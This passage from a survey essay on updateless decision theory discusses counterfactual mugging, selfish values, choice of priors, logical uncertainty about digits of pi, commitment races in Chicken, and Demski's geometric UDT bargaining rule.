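She chooses H without changing any probabilities. Tails keeps its 999/1,000, but nothing that happens after tails matters to her.

This works in general. Let E be the set of worlds that fit what she has observed. If she gives every other world a utility of zero, her prior expected utility is the left-hand side of

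Σ_{w in E} P(w) × u(w) = P(E) × Σ_w P(w | E) × u(w)

The sum on the right is her posterior expected utility. As long as her choice can't affect E, the factor P(E) is the same for every act, so both sides rank the acts in the same order. Her refusal could therefore come either from updating or from not caring about outcomes in roles she does not occupy, and nobody could tell which from the refusal alone.

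She might also care a little about the other world. Let *k* be the weight she gives it, compared with 1 for her own. Paying Omega in Nesov's mugging is then worth −$50 + *k* × $5,000, so she should pay if *k* is above 1%. Dai has suggested such partial concern as a possibility, and pointed out that it would explain refusing when the prize is only $101. Paying for that prize requires *k* to be above 99%. In Fallenstein's version, a *k* of just over 0.1% is enough to make T the better choice.

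Fallenstein replied that a person's values are part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory should not correct them. Anyone who doesn't care about a good future unless she gets to live in it should choose H. But UDT still makes a difference for a completely selfless person. If she updates, she will also choose H, because she is sure that the coin landed heads and wants to save the world, whereas UDT recommends T.

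### Two strangers and a coin

In the two-person version of the mugging, a coin decides which of two strangers, Anna or Ben, is asked to pay $100 so that the other gets $10,000. Before the toss, both would sign a binding agreement to pay if asked, since it has an expected value of $4,950 for each of them. Now suppose they have no such agreement and the coin picks Anna. If she is selfish, she refuses, because paying would cost her $100 and benefit only Ben, whom she doesn't care about.

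If Anna values only her own money, UDT gives her a reason to be willing to pay only if her choice is linked to Ben's. Being willing costs her $50 on average, and whether she can win the prize depends on whether Ben would pay. If her willingness raises the probability that Ben is willing by more than one percentage point, her expected gain exceeds the $50. So two selfish strangers who follow UDT and think alike will both pay. If Anna updates on the coin having picked her, even a perfect link gives her no reason to pay, because Ben's willingness would have mattered only if the coin had picked him.

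The reader who proposed the four outcomes wondered whether UDT should also restrict the utility functions it accepts, perhaps by placing the decider behind a veil of ignorance about who she is. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this idea to judge social arrangements. Harsanyi imagined a chooser who has an equal chance of being each person in society and so wants the highest average utility. Rawls didn't let the chooser assign such probabilities, and argued that she would pick principles that make the worst-off people as well off as possible.

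Anna and Ben's agreement resembles Harsanyi's choice, and both have an expected value of $4,950, the average of −$100 and $10,000. They differ if we remove the coin. Suppose Anna was always going to be the one who could pay, and Ben the one who would benefit. If money measures utility equally well for both of them, Harsanyi's chooser still wants Anna to pay. But Anna's prior expected utility from paying is now −$100, so she would refuse to sign the agreement even in advance.

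| Standpoint | What it looks at | Could the payer have had the other role? |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's mugging | One agent's average over heads and tails | Yes, judging by the prior |
| Two strangers with a coin | Each stranger's own average over both roles | Yes |
| Harsanyi's veil | The average over different people | Not necessarily |
| Rawls's veil | The worst-off position | Not necessarily |

Harsanyi therefore has to compare one person's utility with another's, which Anna doesn't need to do when she works out her own prospects. Rawls's rule would reject the deal even with the coin, because someone always ends up $100 worse off than without it. (He meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, so this is only an illustration.)

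Someone could reasonably pay Omega and still refuse to pay for a stranger's benefit. Beluga, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, defends such an egoist in the discussion of their post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. The egoist pays Omega because the person who sees heads and the one who sees tails would both have grown out of the same past self, and the payment increases their total fortune. But she feels no such tie to a stranger who might have existed in her place. This seems a natural extension of ordinary selfishness, though it relies on a view about whom to care about, which UDT doesn't supply.

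### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

Dai thinks that UDT can't represent the selfishness people seem to have. Its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which of the people in it is "me". Two copies with the same code and utility function must therefore rank histories in the same order. The function could favour whichever copy is in the left-hand room, but then both copies would favour that one. If someone copied a typical selfish human, each copy would care more about itself than about the other. Philosophers call values like these indexical, because they depend on who "I" refers to.

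Dai suspects that indexical values explain much of the resistance to UDT's advice. In one version of MacAskill's bomb case, the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb in Left. A selfish person looking at the bomb might reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing once she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. She therefore takes Right. UDT can't give her this advice, because a simulated agent that follows UDT cares about the real person's $100 as much as the real person does. One reader objected that she would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. Dai answered that she hadn't, and that he didn't know how to fault her choice without showing that her values were wrong.

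In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. Its utility depends on what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designers include a detailed description of the agent it should favour.
3. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

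The first and third designs refuse to pay Omega. The second doesn't fit humans, who aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter thought a brain might not need such a description, since it could point to the person it is in, much as a stored file position refers to data on whichever computer holds it. That may explain how selfishness begins, but two copies of such a brain would point to different people, so their values would still diverge.

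An example from the same discussion shows why an agent might not want to stay selfish in this way. Someone is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she expects both copies to be her future selves, so she wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. But if the chooser is as selfish as she is, it will take the one unit for itself. She would therefore like to change her values before she is copied.

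But it is unclear what she should change her values to. An agent of the third kind would freeze its values as they are now and continue to favour the person it has become. A human might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and undo them. Undoing all of them would take her back to caring about everyone, so she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say which is right, and also leaves open the option of keeping the inconsistent values on the grounds that we don't want to reason in too alien a way.

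If the third design describes people, refusing to pay Omega is a lot like impatience. Someone who plans to save and then spends has come to value the rewards differently, and so has someone who cared about both sides of the coin before the toss but only about tails afterwards. A participant in a later discussion of Dai's problem makes this comparison and thinks that rational copies, like the earlier and later selves of an impatient person, should negotiate a common set of values. Dai still listed the problem as open in 2023. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* asks whether indexical values can be correct if nearly all agents able to modify themselves would give them up. But the rarity of these values wouldn't show that they are mistaken, since most of those agents would have lost them because of an earlier self's choice.

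### What would a selfish person pay?

Dai remarked that UDT turns problems about self-location into ethical problems. He illustrated this with Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally plausible theories, and the second implies a universe with a trillion times as many people as the first. The philosopher says that his own existence makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely, so nobody needs to run the experiment that would decide between them.

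In Dai's version, the experiment costs a dollar, and skipping it leads to someone's death if the first theory is true. A UDT agent keeps the two theories at even odds. But the same decision occurs a trillion times as often under the second theory, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. The agent has to decide whether many small savings can outweigh a death. Dai has wavered between adjusting his ethics to fit his beliefs about such cases and adjusting his beliefs to fit his ethics.

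In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) likewise argued that the right choice depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. To see what this means for selfish agents, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person after heads or two after tails, each in a separate cell. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. People who want the largest total should pay up to 67 cents, and those who want the highest average up to 50 cents, just like the two kinds of Sleeping Beauty.

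Armstrong at first put selfish people with those who care about the average. If everyone receives a dollar, a selfish person's utility rises by one, and so does the average, whereas the total after tails rises by two. Beluga disagreed, and argued for 67 cents by imagining a gnome in each of two cells before the toss. Each gnome will adopt the goals of whoever appears in its cell. From a gnome's point of view there are four equally likely cases. In one, the coin lands heads and nobody appears. In another, it lands heads and somebody does. In the other two, it lands tails and somebody appears. If the ticket costs *x* dollars, buying it is worth

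0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × (1 − *x*) = 0.5 − 0.75*x*

which is positive up to a price of 67 cents.

Armstrong accepted a refined form of this argument that didn't need the gnomes, but concluded that there is more than one way to be selfish. Suppose the machine creates Jack and Roger after tails, but only one of them after heads. One kind of selfish Jack gives no weight to the world where only Roger exists, and pays up to 67 cents. Another kind regards the sole person after heads as himself, whether that person is Jack or Roger, much as one might treat a perfect copy of a friend as the friend. For him the ticket is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × (1 − *x*), so he pays up to 50 cents. In ordinary life, where nobody is copied, both kinds of selfishness lead to the same choices.

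The second kind can lead to odd behaviour. A commenter pointed out that, in one form of it, someone who doesn't know which cell she is in would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket, but would pay up to 67 cents on learning which cell it was, whichever the answer, even though the cell makes no difference to the ticket. Armstrong thought the oddity would disappear once the person took into account the link between her decision and the other person's, but the commenter disagreed.

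Armstrong's approach lets a UDT agent be selfish if someone first specifies how much the agent values every possible world, including those it isn't in, and those values then stay fixed. The approach doesn't solve Dai's problem of people whose values seem to shift when they learn who they are.

### Deciders who never exist

Fallenstein thought that the option of giving other worlds zero weight needed a better answer than "values are part of the problem", and offered two. The first uses what she calls an l-zombie (short for "logical philosophical zombie"), a person who could have existed but doesn't. An l-zombie's thinking is a computation that would produce definite answers if it were run, but nothing ever runs it, so the l-zombie isn't conscious. Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be big enough to contain every possible human brain.

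If there are l-zombies, they would also reason "I am conscious, so I exist", and they would be wrong. Normally this does no harm, since nothing depends on what they conclude, and everyone who actually has the thought is right. Fallenstein therefore accepts this reasoning as a way of forming beliefs. But in her mugging scenario, the mistake can be disastrous. If the coin lands tails, the person who hears Omega announce heads is an l-zombie. Omega predicts the l-zombie's choice, perhaps without simulating her, and acts on it in the real world. The l-zombie reasons exactly as the real person would after heads. If both conclude that the coin must have landed heads and choose H, the world ends in 999 cases out of 1,000.

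The argument also covers cases where nobody could have made a commitment in time. Suppose the toss took place a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green after the opposite result. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying. In 2010 Fallenstein concluded that people shouldn't pay in this case. She later changed her mind, because under a green sky we would have been l-zombies, and Omega would still have acted on its prediction of what we would do. (She adds that someone who chooses T in her mugging should do so sadly, because anyone who actually feels anything while choosing lives in the world that is about to end.)

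Some readers doubted that Omega could work out what a person would do without, in effect, simulating her. Others replied that if a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, one can guess what it does to 10,000 without running it. The doubt would do little to justify refusing to pay, because if prediction does require simulating the person, she might be the simulation, which gives her a different reason to pay.

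Someone who gives other worlds zero weight can agree that their reasoning would affect those worlds and still not care. Fallenstein responds by asking what she would value if she turned out to be an l-zombie with influence over the real world, and finds that she definitely wouldn't stop caring altogether. That is convincing when the survival of humanity is at stake, since most people want humanity to survive whether or not they are there to see it. It is much less convincing for Nesov's $10,000, because someone who wants money only to spend it has no obvious reason to want it for a counterpart in a world they aren't in.

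### Choosing whether to exist

Fallenstein's second answer concerns cases where the agent's choice affects whether it is ever in a position to choose. Her original example involves torture, but she agreed that a loss of $1 would have made the same point, so this version uses $1. Omega wakes someone in 2100 and hands her a button that costs $1 to press. It explains that it gives her the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that she would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that she wouldn't. Otherwise it would have woken her without giving her a button. Pressing has no effect on humanity's fate, which is already settled.

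Let the two fates be equally likely beforehand, let Omega be right 99% of the time, and let extinction be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If her policy is to press, then holding the button makes it 99% likely that humanity has flourished. If her policy is not to press, it makes extinction 99% likely. Once she updates, the two policies seem to be worth

Press: −0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1 = −$10,001

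Don't press: −0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$990,000

so she presses, as though she could save humanity for a dollar. Judged by the prior, humanity has an even chance under both policies, and a policy of pressing just costs her $1 in half of all cases. A UDT agent doesn't press.

She still presses if she gives zero weight to every case in which she has no button. She has an even chance of getting the button under either policy, so this only halves both figures. Fallenstein accepts that a person who truly had such preferences ought to press, but doubts that anyone does. Such a person would have to be indifferent even to a version of herself who was identical to her until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a button.

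Fallenstein's conclusion that trying to update is hopeless in general is too strong, because the example is a better objection to one way of updating than to updating as such. Someone who compares $10,001 with $990,000 is treating pressing as good news about humanity, just as the homeowner pays the XOR blackmailer because paying means that there are no termites. A causal decision theorist can update on having the button and still leave it alone, because all pressing would do is cost her a dollar.

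Another of her cases does separate the preference from the update. Omega creates an agent only if it predicts, without error, that the agent will press a certain button. If the agent values the world at 5 when it exists and presses, and counts worlds without itself as zero, it compares 5 with 0 and presses. Subtracting 10 from the utility of every outcome shouldn't affect anyone's choice. But the world with the agent in it is then worth −5, while worlds without it still count as zero, so the agent no longer presses. A commenter on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* gives the same warning about such zeros.

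The zero has become a judgement about how good or bad it is never to exist. Bayesian updating doesn't use such a number, and it can't assign probabilities given that the agent exists and won't press, because that never happens. Someone who says she cares only about worlds she is in therefore has to decide how good or bad her own absence is. She doesn't have to decide this in Nesov's mugging, because Omega asks for the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not she would pay.

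## Which prior should an updateless agent use?

Even an agent that cares about heads and tails equally needs a probability for each to work out what paying Omega is worth. Every Bayesian agent starts with a prior, but if the agent updates, its prior usually matters less as evidence comes in. An updateless agent keeps using its original prior to compare policies. This does no harm with bets like the one on the urn, but in cases like counterfactual mugging, no later evidence can correct a mistake in the prior.

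### A predictor who rewards refusal

No-mega, the rival predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, shows how much can depend on the prior. Suppose the agent initially gives Omega's game a probability of *m* and a visit from No-mega a probability of *n*. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying is then worth

*m* × $4,950 − *n* × $10,000

so paying is better only if No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. (If one of the two is sure to appear, this is the 33% limit again.) It doesn't help that both are wildly improbable, because only the ratio matters.

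In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader replied that the problem takes Omega's existence as given. Once Omega has appeared, its probability is about 1, while No-mega's is still close to zero. Another reader objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update. If it uses the prior it had before anyone appeared, it has no evidence for Omega over No-mega. If it uses everything it knows now, it also knows that the coin landed tails, so it would only lose $100 by paying.

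That objection seems right, because the reply uses the agent's evidence to dismiss No-mega but not to dismiss heads. Another comment avoids the update by making a claim about the prior. For every No-mega there might be a "Metanomega", who rewards people who *would* pay Omega. If the two are equally likely and equally generous, they cancel out, and paying is again worth *m* × $4,950. But the agent would have to justify that assumption.

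Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out a similar gap in the original problem. In the story, the coin has landed tails, yet we give UDT a prior in which heads has a probability of 1/2. We include Omega's honesty and skill in the prior but leave out the result of the toss. Most readers do this without thinking, and Demski believes the step deserves much more study.

Choosing a prior gets harder when the agent has been investigating the facts for a long time. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong writer MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 if it were blue. Because the stakes are equal, the agent should pay if its prior probability of red is above 1/2. But this agent has been investigating the marble for years, and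 its estimate has gone up and down. Suppose it was 60% five years ago and 40% last week. Under UDT, the agent should pay if it uses the older estimate as its prior and refuse if it uses the newer one.

One reader suggested using the agent's current beliefs, but these include Omega's announcement that the marble is blue, so the agent would always refuse. Another reader suggested excluding the announcement, and compared this to the way courts try to avoid hindsight bias. That still doesn't settle whether to use last week's estimate or the one from five years ago.

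### A digit of pi instead of a coin

An agent can also be unsure about mathematics. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov has Omega look up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and treat an even digit as tails and an odd one as heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100.

Let *h* be the prior probability that the digit is odd. As with the coin, paying is the better policy if *h* is above 1/101. A UDT agent that has never calculated the digit might set *h* at 1/2, which makes paying worth $4,950, so it pays. If its prior already included the digit, *h* would be zero, paying would be worth −$100, and the agent would refuse.

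Ignorance of this kind can be hard to build into an agent. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes trying to do it with universal induction, a method of prediction that favours sequences a short program can generate. Because a short program can generate the digits of pi, a powerful inductor predicts even late digits correctly without anyone telling it what pi is, so it can't treat one of them as a coin toss.

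Vladimir Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that an agent should pay even after calculating the digit. Suppose an AI doesn't yet have the computing power to find the millionth digit of pi, and has to write a program, P, that will face the mugging later with enough power to find it. The AI collects P's winnings. Choosing whether P pays when asked amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi, it should write a P that pays, even though P will be able to prove that the digit is even.

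Slepnev found the conclusion startling. If an agent should always act as it would have programmed its successor to act, it must keep caring about worlds it has proved impossible. To P, Omega's request may look like a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. The argument gives the ignorant AI a good reason to write a P that pays. It gives an agent that could always calculate the digit less reason to pay, since no earlier version of that agent would have taken the bet.

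### How much mathematics to forget

Dai asked Nesov what would happen if Omega used the 10,000th positive integer instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, or just the number 0. If an agent should pretend not to know the digit of pi, it is unclear why it shouldn't do the same for the others.

Nesov's answer relies on how Omega makes its prediction. When the digit is in fact odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov imagines Omega finding the step in the agent's program that checks the digit, reversing the result, and running the rest. This is easy enough for a remote digit of pi, because hardly anything else in the program depends on it. But whether 1 is even affects almost everything the program does, so Omega would have to make far more changes.

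Dai concluded that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if 1 were even. The answer would depend on how Omega happened to edit the program, and an agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite itself to get the favourable prediction. The difficulty goes away if Omega tells the agent whether the digit is odd and the agent doesn't check, because Omega can then run the agent's program on either message.

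Slepnev's readers discussed judging such impossible suppositions by proof length. If the digit is odd, we can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because a false statement implies anything. Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. For an agent that pays whenever Omega asks, the proof that it pays should be short, while the proof that it refuses has to include the calculation of the digit.

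By this test, a fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. The millionth digit of pi would usually qualify, but 1 = 1 would not. Dai wondered why an agent should lose the prize just because somebody finds a very short proof about the digit. The test also gives different results for simple and complicated agents, so it doesn't set a single boundary between mathematics an agent should keep and mathematics it should ignore.

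An agent that set aside too much of its knowledge couldn't evaluate its choices. Without any arithmetic, for example, it couldn't work out that paying is worth $4,950. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski wants an agent ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it misses the structure of the problem and does something random.

Participants in a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety, tried to construct a suitable prior. One attempt, recorded in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, scores every mathematical theory by how many consistency requirements it meets. A theory in which a digit of pi is wrong can then score well, but not perfectly. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different. The workshop also produced an algorithm called UDT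 1.5, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposed a different prior to replace the one in that algorithm.

### Paperclips for staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai turned the dispute about mathematics into a negotiation between two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide both which agent gets control of the universe and what the universe can produce.

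| Millionth digit | Who gets control | Most paperclips possible | Most staples possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | The staple agent | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

In the story the digit is odd. The paperclip agent checks the calculation and gets the same answer. The staple agent then asks it to hand over the universe, because before they knew the digit, they would both have agreed to swap. A policy of swapping gives each an even chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants, instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

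Nesov first thought that the paperclip agent should refuse to hand over the universe. In his view, agents that coordinate should set aside only the knowledge they don't share, and both of these agents know the digit. Dai asked what the paperclip agent should do if, before it could calculate the digit, someone offered to replace it with an agent that would hand over the universe. It would accept, because the replacement raises the expected number of paperclips, so an agent that follows Nesov's rule would earlier have wanted to get rid of it.

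Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he no longer knew how to make such decisions. Dai replied that he was similarly unsure. Dai thought the problem might matter to two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, before they know how powerful the AI will be or how easily it can achieve each goal. Or they could let the AI work out a bargain later, when those facts may favour one of them.

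### Paying every week

Demski uses a repeated mugging to show what can go wrong if an agent never revises its prior. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 every week, provided the agent would have paid that week's $100 after tails. If the agent values each dollar equally, every payment is as good a deal under the prior as the first, so a UDT agent keeps paying and has given away $10,000 after 100 weeks.

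Someone who accepts the single mugging could accept this too, because the heads side gains 100 times what the tails side loses. Demski's other example is harder to accept. Let an agent's prior include Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who would act like an updating agent everywhere else. If Lizard World has probability *q* and its reward is *R*, the agent refuses Omega on Earth whenever

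*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × $4,950

If *q* is one in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse for the lizards' sake, even if it spends its whole life on Earth and never sees a lizard.

A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that this problem was special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might think it likely that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for avoiding apples, and might therefore never eat one. The reader asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems. It would, but the UDT agent needs a better prior than the Bayesian does. The Bayesian keeps avoiding apples because nothing she sees could count against such a God, whereas the UDT agent's choices can still depend on a world that it has already ruled out.

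Demski considers requiring an agent to eventually update on everything it sees, even if only after a long delay. With a delay of one year, the agent would pay Omega 52 times and then stop. It would also stop obeying the lizards a year after learning that it lives on Earth. A drawback is that an agent that foresees the 53rd request would like to remove the rule that will make it refuse. Demski uses the rule to show that UDT can conflict with learning, which we rely on when we assume that the agent knows what problem it faces. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must follow such a rule.

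Cole Wyeth makes a related complaint in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). After a week of talking to people who work on UDT, Wyeth found no agreement on how far back an agent should go to find its prior. Some would go back to before the agent existed and use a prior that assumes no knowledge of the universe. If the prior also covers mathematics, the agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

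Wyeth suggests an agent that starts with EDT and commits to policies using everything it knows at the time. This agent can do some mathematics before it commits. But if it can rewrite itself as soon as it starts running, it may commit while it still knows almost nothing.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Under this assumption, for every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. They present this as a point in UDT's favour, since a CDT agent may want to replace its own decision theory. But the expected utility calculation uses the agent's own prior, and the proof works for any prior, including one that contains Lizard World. The result therefore counts against the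 hope that an agent with a bad prior would notice and repair itself.

### Racing to commit

Different priors also cause trouble when agents interact. Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an agent has to choose between using what it learns and protecting itself from exploitation. If its actions depend on what it learns, it can respond well to the situation it is in, but other agents can take advantage of its predictable responses.

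Soto's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a driver gets 0 if she dares and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, encourages the other to dare, which leaves her with −1. If she thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve if she commits to daring, her expected payoff from committing is −0.5, so she commits.

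The other driver may reason the same way. If both commit before learning about each other, they crash and lose 10 each. People call this a commitment race, because each driver wants to commit first and further thought might reveal something that weakens her position. Each driver followed the best policy by her own prior, but that prior was wrong about the other driver.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description of agents that are afraid to learn. An updateless agent can look at anything, since it responds to information only in ways its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his talk of fear was partly a caricature. The agent still has to use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors may settle on policies that clash, even if none of them avoids information.

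Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat humans, but not copies of itself. Similarly, smarter agents may get better at both cooperating with and exploiting each other. This is a reason not to assume that they will coordinate, though it doesn't show that they will fail.

One reader proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated. It would also have no reason to stop thinking about what another driver might do. Soto answered that the distinction between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that agents that ignore it could still exploit one that follows it. The reader was willing to accept some losses. The proposal gives a clear answer to how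 much mathematics an agent should forget (none), but an agent that followed it would turn down the favourable bet in Slepnev's argument.

### Revising the prior

A prior can also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility that turns out to matter. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond when it becomes aware of such a possibility. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its old plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of the possibility then, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

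In another version of Chicken, the payoffs are the same, but Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and knows how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare no matter what, so she plans to dare. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does.

| Alice's response when the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
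|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve (open-minded) | −1 | −1 |

If she decides that she should have given a crazy predictor a prior probability of 1/2, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. She would dare if the revised probability were below 1/10. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't treat the predictor's daring as evidence that it is crazy, and seeing it dare only makes her think of that possibility.

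An open-minded Alice can be exploited. A normal predictor that foresees her change of mind will dare on purpose, and she will lose 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever a revision would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid exploitation and also follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They favor following that policy, which seems sensible for Alice if crazy predictors are common enough.

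The idea still needs a rule for setting the revised prior. Under one popular proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. This doesn't determine how likely Alice should consider crazy predictors, so it doesn't settle whether she should dare. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them adds that an agent might also revise its prior after thinking harder about how to set priors.

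Nesov's agent is in a similar position to Alice. It has probably never thought about Omega before Omega appears, so it has no earlier probability for Omega. Under the open-minded view, it can include Omega in its prior without updating on Omega's arrival. But an agent that can think of Omega can also think of No-mega, and it needs a probability for each.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (2025), by Demski, gives a formula for open-mindedness. In his example, an AI's designers know that humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability. The AI can find out which within seconds of starting. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

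If people care only about the world they live in, UDT works well. Making whatever people turn out to value has a prior expected utility of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But suppose rainbow-lovers want rainbows in the puppy-lovers' world just as much as in their own, and puppy-lovers feel the same way about puppies. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Value if humans love rainbows | Value if humans love puppies | Prior expected utility |
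|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows everywhere. If humans in fact love puppies, the AI knows this within seconds and ignores it.

Demski treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and applies the Nash bargaining solution. *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) describes this as a standard way for agents with different goals and beliefs to work together. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree. In geometric UDT, the fallback is the policy an updating agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback:

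[EU₁(π) − EU₁(fallback)] × [EU₂(π) − EU₂(fallback)]

with one factor for each hypothesis. It never considers a policy that makes any hypothesis worse off than its fallback. (Without that restriction, as a reader noticed, two losses would multiply to give a positive number.)

In the example, the fallback is to make what humans value. Extra rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so there is nothing to trade and the AI keeps to the fallback. This policy is still the best under some prior, though not the designers' original one. If rainbows have a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, all three policies are worth about 94.7. Demski calls this a "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior of 50%.

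One reader thought UDT was right to make rainbows. If nosy people don't mind which world they are in, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe how much people value each thing. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about what people really value, he wants a guarantee that the AI won't sacrifice those values. This guarantee lowers prior expected utility, so it won't convince someone whose only standard is the average.

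The method also fails if every gain under one hypothesis is an equal loss under another. No policy can then benefit both, so the product can't rise above zero, even if some change would be better under all the other hypotheses. In a broad enough set, every hypothesis might have such an opposite. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition large enough to be almost sure to include human values, but he doesn't say how to choose it.

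The result also depends on how the agent divides possible worlds into hypotheses. We can see this by applying the rule to the mugging, with an updating agent that refuses every request as the fallback.

| | Heads and tails in one hypothesis | Heads and tails as separate hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's original mugging | Paying gains $4,950, so the agent pays | Paying gains heads $10,000 and costs tails $100, so the agent refuses |
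| Omega asks whichever way the coin lands | Always paying gains $9,900, so the agent pays | Always paying gains each side $9,900, so the agent pays |

With a single hypothesis, the rule is the same as UDT. Dividing the worlds into more hypotheses protects more of them from losing out, which makes the agent behave more like one that updates. Demski also offers a version that weights each gain by the probability of its hypothesis, so that the division matters less. The agent would still refuse to pay in Nesov's mugging under this version, because paying leaves the tails hypothesis $100 below its fallback whatever the weights are.
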